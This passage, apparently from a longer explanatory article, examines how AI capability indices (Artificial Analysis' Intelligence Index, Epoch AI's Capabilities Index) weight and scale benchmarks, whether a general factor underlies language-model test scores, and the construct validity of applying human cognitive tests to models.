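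### The case for and against equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues give each domain the same weight to "prioritize breadth", so perfecting one ability adds no more than ten points to the total. Equal weights are also easy to understand, and they avoid claims that nobody can yet support, such as that reasoning matters three times as much as hearing.

The total still depends on how the designers divide and weight the abilities. With the same test results, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 65% if the three memory domains were merged into one and the resulting eight domains counted equally. It would instead fall to 52% if the original domains were kept but memory storage counted double because so much else depends on it.

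Different weights could change the two models' totals but could not put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 scored at least as high in every domain. Weights can determine the ranking when each model outscores the other in at least one domain, as is usual among the leading models of 2026.

### A weighted average of benchmarks

The Intelligence Index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories. Unlike the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, it does not start from a theory of human abilities. The company chooses tests that resemble the ways people use AI. These are the weights in version 5.0.1:

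| Category (25% each) | Test | Weight | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Produce reports and other files for business projects |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Carry out office routines across several simulated apps |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Make changes to open-source software |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Complete tasks by typing commands to a computer |
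| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Carry out scientific research tasks on a computer |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | Solve difficult physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Recall facts without making them up |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer hard questions in many subjects |

Strengths make up for weaknesses in this index too. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. Its total of 26.0 doesn't show that its score for knowledge work was about three times its score for science.

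A model can make up for weak coding with strong science when the scores are combined, but some of the tests are much stricter and don't let it make up for a serious mistake by doing the rest of a task well. A software change in FrontierCode gets zero if it fails any essential check, and an answer in GDP.pdf must meet every criterion. In AutomationBench-AA, a model that breaks a safety rule gets nothing for that task, however much of the work it completed.

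Artificial Analysis has to put all the results on the same scale before averaging them. Most tests already produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a number originally used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. AI judges compare two models' work on the same task, and the ratings also reflect how many fixed criteria each model meets. The company subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 becomes 50%. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect of the same rating difference on the index. A test's influence therefore depends on how widely its scores vary, as well as on its official weight. A saturated test has almost no influence on the ranking, because the leading models all get nearly the same score.

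This is one reason the tests keep changing. VentureBeat reports that version 4.0 dropped three popular benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. Artificial Analysis then introduced version 5 in stages. In September 2026, version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, removed a saturated set of science questions called GPQA Diamond, and gave more weight to private tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 4.3 added AutomationBench-AA and a newer Terminal-Bench.

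Scores from different versions of an index are not comparable. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 but 50 on version 4.3 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), because the tests had become harder. A chart that joined the two versions would wrongly show a decline in AI.

Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the current version of the Intelligence Index in mid-November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was second with about 62, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59.

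A high score does not measure general intelligence as the human profiles define it. The index is mostly text-based and in English, and the company tests speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately. The index does not test long-term memory storage. The AA-Briefcase projects span several simulated weeks, but a model starts each task afresh, with standard files instead of its own earlier work, so an inability to store long-term memories would not lower its score.

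### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A simple average works only if every model is tested on every benchmark, which is rarely possible over several years. Old benchmarks are too easy for new models, old models would score close to zero on new benchmarks, and developers often publish results only for the benchmarks they prefer. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gathered 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

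The research organisation Epoch AI bases its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now uses 41 benchmarks, on their method. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the paper, and some of its researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch AI owns and runs the index independently.

The method comes from item response theory (IRT), which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. A student who gets 70% on a hard paper, for example, may be better than one who gets 80% on an easy paper. Epoch AI treats each benchmark rather like a single exam question, with a percentage score instead of a right or wrong answer. Epoch AI uses this formula:

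expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI value.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C.
- α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, C − D is zero and the expected score is 50%. More capable models score above 50% and less capable ones below it. The expected scores form an S-shaped (logistic) curve that is flat near 0% and 100% and steepest in the middle.

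Epoch AI illustrates the slope with ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

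For a model at 150, C − D is 4.6. Multiplying by the slope gives 0.37 for WeirdML and 0.97 for ARC-AGI, and the formula converts these to 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI separates models close to its own level more sharply, but WeirdML remains useful over a much wider range.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

Models that have no test in common can be compared through other models that were tested on several benchmarks. Suppose an old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 73% on a hard one. We can't tell from these scores alone how far apart the models are. But suppose a third model was tested on both and scored 88% on the easy benchmark, above the old model, and 27% on the hard one, below the new model.

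If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the formula gives the following distances:

1. The third model's 88% places it 20 points above the difficulty of the easy benchmark.
2. Its 27% places it 10 points below the difficulty of the hard benchmark, so the hard benchmark is 30 points more difficult than the easy one.
3. The old model's 73% places it 10 points above the easy benchmark, and the new model's 73% places it 10 points above the hard one.
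4. The new model is therefore 30 points ahead of the old one.

In practice the slopes are unknown too, and a single linking model might be unusually good at one of the benchmarks. Epoch AI therefore estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from all the available results. It includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% reveal little about its capability. The calculation does not use a model's release date, maker or training compute, so any rise in estimated capability over time comes from the benchmark scores.

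In this index, a benchmark has more influence on a model's value if its slope is steep, its results are consistent and its difficulty is close to the model's level. Nobody sets these weights by hand, but people still choose the benchmarks. If they include many coding tests and no memory tests, coding will strongly influence the index and memory will have no influence. Strengths can also make up for weaknesses, because each model gets only one capability number. Ho and colleagues accept that a single number does not fully capture real abilities and say they chose one for simplicity.

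Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model had yet done well on them. Developers may also skew the scores by publishing only flattering results or training their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, which limits selective reporting but does not stop developers from training for the tests.

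### Anchors, uncertainty and the leading models

The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so its predictions stay the same if 100 is added to every value, or if every value is doubled and the slopes are halved. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale once used the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues used a different scale, on which GPT-5 had a value of 2.65. Because the scale is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not twice as capable as one at 75. The index has no maximum.

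The two anchor models have fixed values, so they have no interval. Epoch AI gives every other model a 90% credible interval, a range that has a 90% chance of containing the model's value if the statistical assumptions are right. The values below are from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
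| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The intervals of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap almost completely, so the 0.8-point difference is too small to tell which is better. The intervals of o1 and GPT-4.5 do not overlap. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 two months after o1, but only o1 is a reasoning model.

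Newer models have since moved ahead. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra took the lead with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, while Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 were both at 166. Fable 5.1 had gained two points since Lee's report. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds new results, so a model's score can change without a new test. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places.

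Epoch AI also calculates separate values for some fields. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. The 170 means that Astra did as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general value of 170. Fable 5.1 did better than Astra in software engineering, with 167, although its general value was lower.

### Are index points equal units?

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on its index should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this, arguing that the size of each point comes from the choice of formula, not from anything the benchmarks measure.

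On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.1, improving from 50% to 73% adds ten points, and so does improving from 88% to 95%. Treating these two improvements as equally large is an assumption. Going from 88% to 95% might be a minor refinement in a trivia quiz but a huge advance in a test of self-driving cars. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark results just as well and would space the models differently.

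The essay treats this as a fairly minor problem for the overall picture, since models' ECI values and their ranks correlate at about 0.97. But that correlation also means the exact distances between scores add little information beyond the order. Rank would be a poor measure of progress, because a company that released ten small upgrades instead of one large one would appear to have advanced ten times as far.

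A more serious problem is that people design benchmarks to suit the models of the day. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks became better at detecting small differences, models might still make large gains on each new benchmark, and progress could look steady. The formula can separate changes in the models from changes in the tests only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape, which, according to the essay, is doubtful. Without that assumption, the data support a ranking of the models but not the distances between them.

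The same models' progress can look linear on Epoch AI's index and exponential on another measure. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability value predicts the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well, accounting for 85% of the variation. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. A steady rise of 14 points a year would then mean that time horizons grow about sevenfold each year. The benchmark data cannot show which measure better reflects the growth of "true" ability. Epoch AI warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index.

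### What the index can still support

Models can be ranked by score even if the points are not equally spaced, because a model that does better on a wide range of benchmarks is probably more capable at the kinds of task they contain. The order of two models is reliable only when the difference between their scores is large compared with the uncertainty, as it is for o1 and GPT-4.5.

The objection also doesn't apply to time lags. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) scored about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Stretching or squeezing the scale would change both scores equally, so the lag would stay the same. The lag could still be misleading if open models are trained more heavily for the benchmarks, as Epoch AI suspects some are.

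Trends in the index need more care because they differ between types of model. Epoch AI found that the record score rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 points a year among models without reasoning. Extending a line through the record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 gave a score of 165 or 166 for September, and GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166. The trend is therefore useful for predicting future models' index scores, which can in turn be used to predict their scores on particular benchmarks.

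It is less clear that AI ability itself began to improve faster. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the index increased by 90% around April 2024, and that METR's time horizons also began to grow faster that year. According to the essay on units, the second finding may not independently confirm the first, because both measures might reflect the same change in how people test AI. The advantage of reasoning models over others released at about the same time is firmer evidence that something real changed, because it depends only on how the models rank.

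The index has no point on its scale that marks AGI, and none of these uses requires one. It compares AI models with one another, not with people, so the top-ranked model may still not be good enough for a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither of the two leading models met the standard expected of an employee when tested on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

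## Do the abilities of AI models rise and fall together?

One number can describe AI models well only if models that do well on some benchmarks also tend to do well on others. Averaging unrelated results would be like averaging a person's height and bank balance. More than a century ago, psychologists studied whether people who do well on some tests also tend to do well on others, and researchers now apply their methods to AI models.

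### Spearman's finding

Charles Spearman's general factor, g, rests on the positive correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. A correlation is 1 if the scores on two tests rise together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if people who score higher on one tend to score lower on the other. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that people's scores on a wide range of mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. Researchers have found similar patterns in orangutans, dogs and deer.

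Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern in 591 language models. These are the correlations among four of their 12 tests:

| | Everyday events | Maths problems | US history | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday events | 1 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Maths problems | 0.58 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| US history | 0.82 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Health | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1 |

Principal component analysis summarises such a table. It puts all the tests on the same scale, then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from one model to another, called the first principal component. For these four tests the weights are nearly equal, so the component is close to a simple average, and it accounts for about 83% of the variation in the scores. It would account for 25% if the tests were unrelated, and 59% if every pair correlated at 0.45, as is typical in people.

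Factor analysis, the method behind CHC theory, tends to give lower percentages because it counts only the variation that tests share and leaves out whatever is specific to each test, including luck. The percentage also depends on the number of tests. With 12 tests that all correlated at 0.45, the first component would account for 50% of the variation instead of 59%. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50%, but percentages from studies with different methods and tests are only roughly comparable.

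### From three factors to one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models from the GPT-3 era on 27 tasks. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.56, but they concluded that the models' abilities were "not monolithic". They found three factors that together accounted for 82% of the variation, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, so a change that improves one ability may harm another. The statistical model fitted the data poorly because 29 models are few for this kind of analysis, but a method better suited to small samples produced similar factors.

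Ilić and Gignac had far more data. In March 2024 they collected results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 were left. They expected four groups of abilities based on CHC theory. Instead they found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation, and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. All the correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.73.

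That average is much higher than in people, partly because of the tests. Some had thousands of questions, which reduces the effect of luck on scores. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average fell to 0.63. The tests were also fairly alike. None covered spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, so the researchers declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence". They also left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning how much each model had learned in training.

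The two studies are more compatible than they seem. The three factors in the 2023 study were positively correlated with one another (0.22 to 0.51), so a general factor could sit above them, as g sits above the broad abilities in CHC theory.

### A dimension called Claudiness

Epoch AI's index gives each model a single capability value, which makes sense only if models rank in a broadly similar order on different benchmarks. To check this, Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which measure how similarly two benchmarks rank the same models. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

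Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single number leaves out. The first component of the index's data accounted for about half the variation and gave positive weights to a wide range of benchmarks. The second component favoured models good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but bad at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This second component was only slightly larger than chance might produce.

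Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But on tasks that nobody had prepared the models for, a high general score would be a good guide to performance in the deep world and a poor one in the contingent world.

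Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but not in software engineering, which fits the same pattern.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, also found that one dimension was not quite enough. They collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of them, and predicted those from the rest. The predictions were best with two dimensions. One was general capability. The other had coding and long documents at one end, and web research and competition mathematics at the other. Four of the five models at the coding end were Claude models, but some agentic tasks fell at the opposite end, unlike in Epoch AI's analysis. Both studies therefore found a dimension beyond general capability,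 but it was not the same in each.

The general dimension still makes many benchmark results redundant. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks to predict its other published scores, with a median error of 3.9 points.

### What more basic tests add

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. They concluded that many benchmarks measure much the same thing. To look for abilities that those benchmarks might miss, they created NeuroCognition, which adapts three tests that psychologists use with people: Raven's pattern puzzles, the Wisconsin card-sorting test, and a search for tokens hidden in boxes, in which the player should avoid reopening boxes that cannot contain one. Each test has picture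 and text versions. Hendrycks and colleagues also use the Raven and Wisconsin tests.

Across ten models, overall NeuroCognition scores correlated at 0.86 with average scores on standard benchmarks, so the basic tests ranked the models much as those benchmarks did. An exception was the picture version of Raven's matrices, which correlated at only 0.09 with the standard average. Among the six models that also had scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, the two tests correlated at 0.87. This could mean that visual reasoning is partly separate from general capability, but with so few models, a true correlation of 0.6 could appear as 0.09 by chance.

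People and models had trouble with the box search for different reasons. Only 11 people took part, and their main difficulty was remembering their earlier moves. They scored 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember them and 0.98 when they could look them up. The models always had a full record of their moves but had trouble using the information, and several scored close to zero on the hardest picture version. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on one version with pictures alone and 0.99 when the same information also appeared as text.

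Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which versions of the tests were hard for people and which were hard for models. The pattern of difficulty for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people's about as well as people's patterns matched one another. The other eight models showed no such match, and some did relatively well on versions where people struggled. Models can therefore share a strong general factor even if most of them struggle with different versions than people do.

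### Has the general factor weakened?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) examined how the general factor has changed over time, using the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

| Models | Number | Variation in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 19 | 90% |
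| All models, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

To remove the trend of improvement over time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by model release date and measured how far each model was above or below it. The first component was still large, so the trend explains only part of its size. Models that were good for their date on one benchmark tended to be good for their date on the others.

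The drop from 92% to 77% is the "fall" in the title. Krakauer attributes the earlier peak to companies all building larger versions of similar models. He thinks the component then weakened because they began to specialise, for example by tuning models for code or training them to reason at length. He reports 64% for the period after September 2024, but from only four models and four benchmarks.

The evidence for a fall is weak. Each period included only seven models, so one unusual model could change the result considerably, and Krakauer's significance tests did not confirm a second component in either period. Saturation could also explain the fall, since the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach the top of a benchmark, the differences between them are due more to chance, so correlations can fall even if the abilities are as closely linked as before.

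Krakauer also argues that the general component hides trade-offs, in which models improve at one thing at the expense of another. After he removed it, the remaining correlations averaged −0.24. But the calculation would produce a similar figure even if no ability harmed another. The component is close to a simple average, so removing it leaves only how far each result lies above or below the model's own average. Those differences must add up to about zero for each model, so with five benchmarks their correlations will average around −0.25.

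Competition mathematics remained positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school mathematics with programming. This suggests some narrower groups of abilities beneath the general one.

### Why the factor may mean something different in models

Among children aged four to sixteen, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing children of the same age. Studies of AI models often combine systems released years apart, which can create a correlation that does not exist among models of the same generation. Here is an invented example:

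| Model | Mathematics | History |
|---|---|---|
| Old A | 10 | 10 |
| Old B | 10 | 30 |
| Old C | 30 | 10 |
| Old D | 30 | 30 |
| New A | 70 | 70 |
| New B | 70 | 90 |
| New C | 90 | 70 |
| New D | 90 | 90 |

The correlation between mathematics and history scores is 0 among the old models, and also among the new ones. Across all eight models, however, it is 0.9, and the first component accounts for 95% of the variation. The high correlation comes from the new models being better at both subjects, perhaps because their developers worked on each one separately.

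Size can have the same effect as age. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) covers 4,395 models and 19 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, but it fell to 0.48 after Kearns allowed for each model's number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. He argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies largely reflected size. Size does not explain everything the tests have in common, however, because the remaining correlation of 0.48 is about as high as the average among people's test scores.

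The models are also less independent than people in a psychological study. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found a strong general factor closely linked to model size. They point out that many entries are modified, merged or compressed versions of a few original models. Counting each version as a separate subject makes the sample look much bigger than it is, and patterns shared by versions of the same few models can dominate the result.

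Developers also train their models on much of the same internet text and try to improve on the same well-known benchmarks. Scores can then rise together without a common underlying ability, as in Epoch AI's contingent world. But training for benchmarks can weaken correlations if some developers do more of it than others. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models' rankings on two mathematics benchmarks became more consistent when every model received the same kind of preparation before the test.

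Missing data can raise correlations as well. Results for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Epoch AI notes that almost any benchmark will rank models released so many years apart in the same order. Models released within a single year are more likely to rank differently from one benchmark to another. If two benchmarks have only a few models in common, their results can correlate highly just because those models were released over many years.

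Researchers sometimes estimate missing benchmark scores. For its analysis of Claudiness, Epoch AI estimated a model's missing scores from the five models with the most similar results. A model with high scores on some benchmarks would usually receive high estimates for the others, so the method assumes some of the agreement between benchmarks that the analysis is meant to test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos avoided this problem in part of their work by using only complete sets of scores, but this left them with very small samples, such as six models on 13 benchmarks.

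### What a strong general factor would justify

A general factor can be a useful summary of test scores without causing them, just as a stock market index summarises share prices without making them rise or fall. Writing about people, Krakauer similarly distinguishes g as a statistical pattern from g as a single mental capacity that produces the pattern. The correlations alone cannot show that such a capacity exists in people or in AI models.

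A strong general factor justifies summarizing models' abilities in one number and ranking them by it, but the order of the top models can depend on how researchers calculate the ranking. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the leaderboard by the general factor, only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed in the top 10%.

Even a perfect general factor would not show that any model has the breadth of a human mind, because correlations don't depend on how high the scores are. If every model lost 20 points on a history test, the test's correlations with other tests would stay the same. In people, too, the general factor appears at every level of ability. Ilić and Gignac mention a proposal to use "artificial general intelligence" for this pattern of correlations, whatever the level of performance. Under that definition, a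 group of weak models could have general intelligence without any of them matching a well-educated adult.

Factor analysis also cannot show that every model lacks an ability. If every model scored zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, there would be no differences to correlate with other scores, and researchers would have to leave the test out. The remaining tests could still produce a very strong general factor for models that are good at mathematics but cannot store long-term memories. To find the gap, researchers would have to compare the models' memory scores with people's.

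## Do the scores measure real abilities and predict new performance?

Comparing a model's memory score with a person's makes sense only if the test measures the same thing in both. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure, and Kearns explains two kinds of evidence for it. Models that do well on one mathematics benchmark should also tend to do well on another (convergent validity). Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should also agree more closely with each other than with scores on a history quiz (discriminant validity). If they don't, the mathematics benchmarks may only measure how good models are at benchmarks in general.

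AI benchmarks pass the first check more easily than the second. Epoch AI found that model rankings are only slightly more similar between two benchmarks in the same category than between two in different categories. A high score on a mathematics test is therefore only modest evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

### When the same score means different things

A test that is valid for people can still be misleading about machines. Measurement invariance means that the same score reflects the same level of ability in two groups. For example, a reasoning test written in English lacks invariance between native speakers and beginners, because a beginner who reasons as well as a native speaker will score lower.

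In a digit span test, the tester reads out a string of digits and the person repeats them. Most adults manage about seven. The person hears the digits only once and has to hold them in mind, which takes the same limited capacity people need to do mental arithmetic or follow long instructions. A difference of two or three digits between people is therefore useful evidence of how well they can do such tasks.

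A language model that repeats 700 digits does not have 100 times a person's working memory in any useful sense, because the digits are still in its context window and it can reread them as it answers. Repeating them shows that the model can copy text, but it is weak evidence that the model can follow the plot of a film. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, regard working memory and processing speed as human categories that reveal little about AI systems.

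Training data can also change what a score means. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that psychological tests are usually short and that their questions, or close copies, have probably appeared in training data. A model may then pass a test of understanding other people's beliefs because the story resembles ones it saw in training, but fail when the situation is new.

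### The "catastrophic paradox"

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, argues that tests based on CHC theory cannot measure language models at all. Reddy collected 1,800 answers from models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and marked each in two ways. Exact matching gave a point only if the answer was identical to the expected one. An AI judge gave credit for the right idea, however the model expressed it.

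| Ability | Average from AI judge | Average from exact matching | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 59% | 42% | 0.69 |
| Crystallised knowledge | 37% | 100% | Cannot be calculated |
| Quantitative reasoning | 71% | 26% | 0.36 |
| Reading and writing | 50% | 10% | 0.33 |

Across all the answers, the two sets of marks correlated at only 0.175. Reddy concludes that human frameworks are "fundamentally incompatible" with this kind of AI and that comparing machine and human intelligence is meaningless.

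The data do not support so strong a conclusion. They show that two ways of marking the same answers disagree, but not whether the questions measure an ability. In Reddy's example, a model asked for the capital of France replies with a full sentence about Paris. The judge gives the answer full marks, while exact matching gives it zero. A person who answered in a full sentence would also lose the point under exact matching. Asking for one-word answers or accepting correct answers in full sentences would fix the problem.

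The results for crystallised knowledge are stranger, because the judge gave lower scores than exact matching did. An answer identical to the correct one must contain the right idea, so a working judge could not reject most exact matches. The abstract is also inconsistent, giving exact-match accuracy in this area as both near zero and 100%. A scoring fault is a more likely explanation than a deep difference between minds.

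Even if the 100% were genuine, it would only be a ceiling effect, and the test would need harder questions. Reddy puts the probability of eight models all getting perfect scores by chance at about 1 in 10^120, but this treats every answer as a coin toss. Models that reliably know the answers could all get perfect scores, just as eight adults could all name the capital of France.

The IQ scores that Reddy derives are no more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash received 121 and Claude Opus 4.1 received 115, although Claude did at least as well in all four abilities under both marking methods. A second formula gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a score of 81.

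To test measurement invariance properly, researchers would give people and models the same questions and check whether the same ones were hard for both. Haznitrama and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, and only two of their ten models had difficulty with the same things as people. This suggests that invariance has to be checked for each test and each kind of model, and that it is too early to draw a single conclusion about all human tests.

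### Results without a human mechanism

Reddy compares giving models human tests to measuring a river's "athleticism" by its speed. The speed is still a good measurement, even though "athleticism" is the wrong word for it. A capability profile can likewise be read as a description of what a system accomplishes. Burnell and colleagues take this approach, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues exclude some of the methods a system might use, which they call "capability contortions".

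This reply answers Reddy's objection, but a profile that makes no claim about mechanisms needs its own evidence that its scores predict anything beyond the test. People's test scores predict their success at work partly because of how people do the tests. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning and practised routines, while AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns. An employer who hires a good programmer can expect someone who plans reasonably well, but the same inference about a model may be wrong.

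### Separating ability from size and noise

Benchmark scores reflect a model's size, its abilities, and measurement errors such as a wrong answer key or a confusing question. Kearns, at Oxford, tried to separate the three. Among earlier methods, factor analysis allows for measurement error but ignores size, while scaling laws, which predict performance from a model's size or the computation used to train it, ignore measurement error. Methods that extract abilities from benchmark scores for use in scaling laws can therefore count quirks of particular tests as abilities.

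Kearns combined the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences abilities, and abilities plus random error produce the scores. Suppose models of a certain size typically score 80% on each of two logic tasks and a sports quiz, but one of them scores 88% and 87% on the logic tasks and 80% on the quiz. Its size explains a score of 80% on all three. The extra points on both logic tasks suggest that it has more logical ability than its size predicts, whereas extra points on only one might be a quirk of that task.

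The combined model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis after adjusting for complexity, and it did not produce a dominant factor that mostly reflected size. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law method did. This is evidence that the abilities it found are more than summaries of the tests used to find them. But all the results came from one public leaderboard, so these predictions were easier than predicting how a model will do in an unfamiliar job.

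### Rating what each question demands

Prunty and colleagues use a high jumper to explain the value of a different approach. If we know only that an athlete has cleared 85% of her jumps, we can't tell whether she will clear the next one, because we don't know how high the bars were. But we can predict that an athlete who can clear two metres will fail at three.

Zhou and colleagues' method, called ADeLe, rates the demands of each question on 18 scales and then estimates a model's ability on the same scales.

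| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | Attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, finding relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, understanding other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences, natural sciences, formal sciences such as mathematics, social sciences and humanities, everyday knowledge |
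| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere) and volume (how long a competent person would need) |

A separate measure, unguessability, records how hard it is to get the answer by luck. A multiple-choice question with four options scores 75%.

The other scales run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, a group of ten randomly chosen people should almost always include someone who can answer a level-1 question. A level-3 question needs a group of 1,000, and a level-5 question a group of 100,000. The levels are judgements based on written descriptions and examples, not results from testing groups of those sizes.

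The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o rates every question on each scale. Zhou and colleagues used 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which required almost 290,000 ratings. Five people checked a sample of 900, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with their consensus.
2. An AI model answers all the questions. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, including GPT-4o and o1.
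3. For each scale, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, and plot how often the model succeeds at each level.
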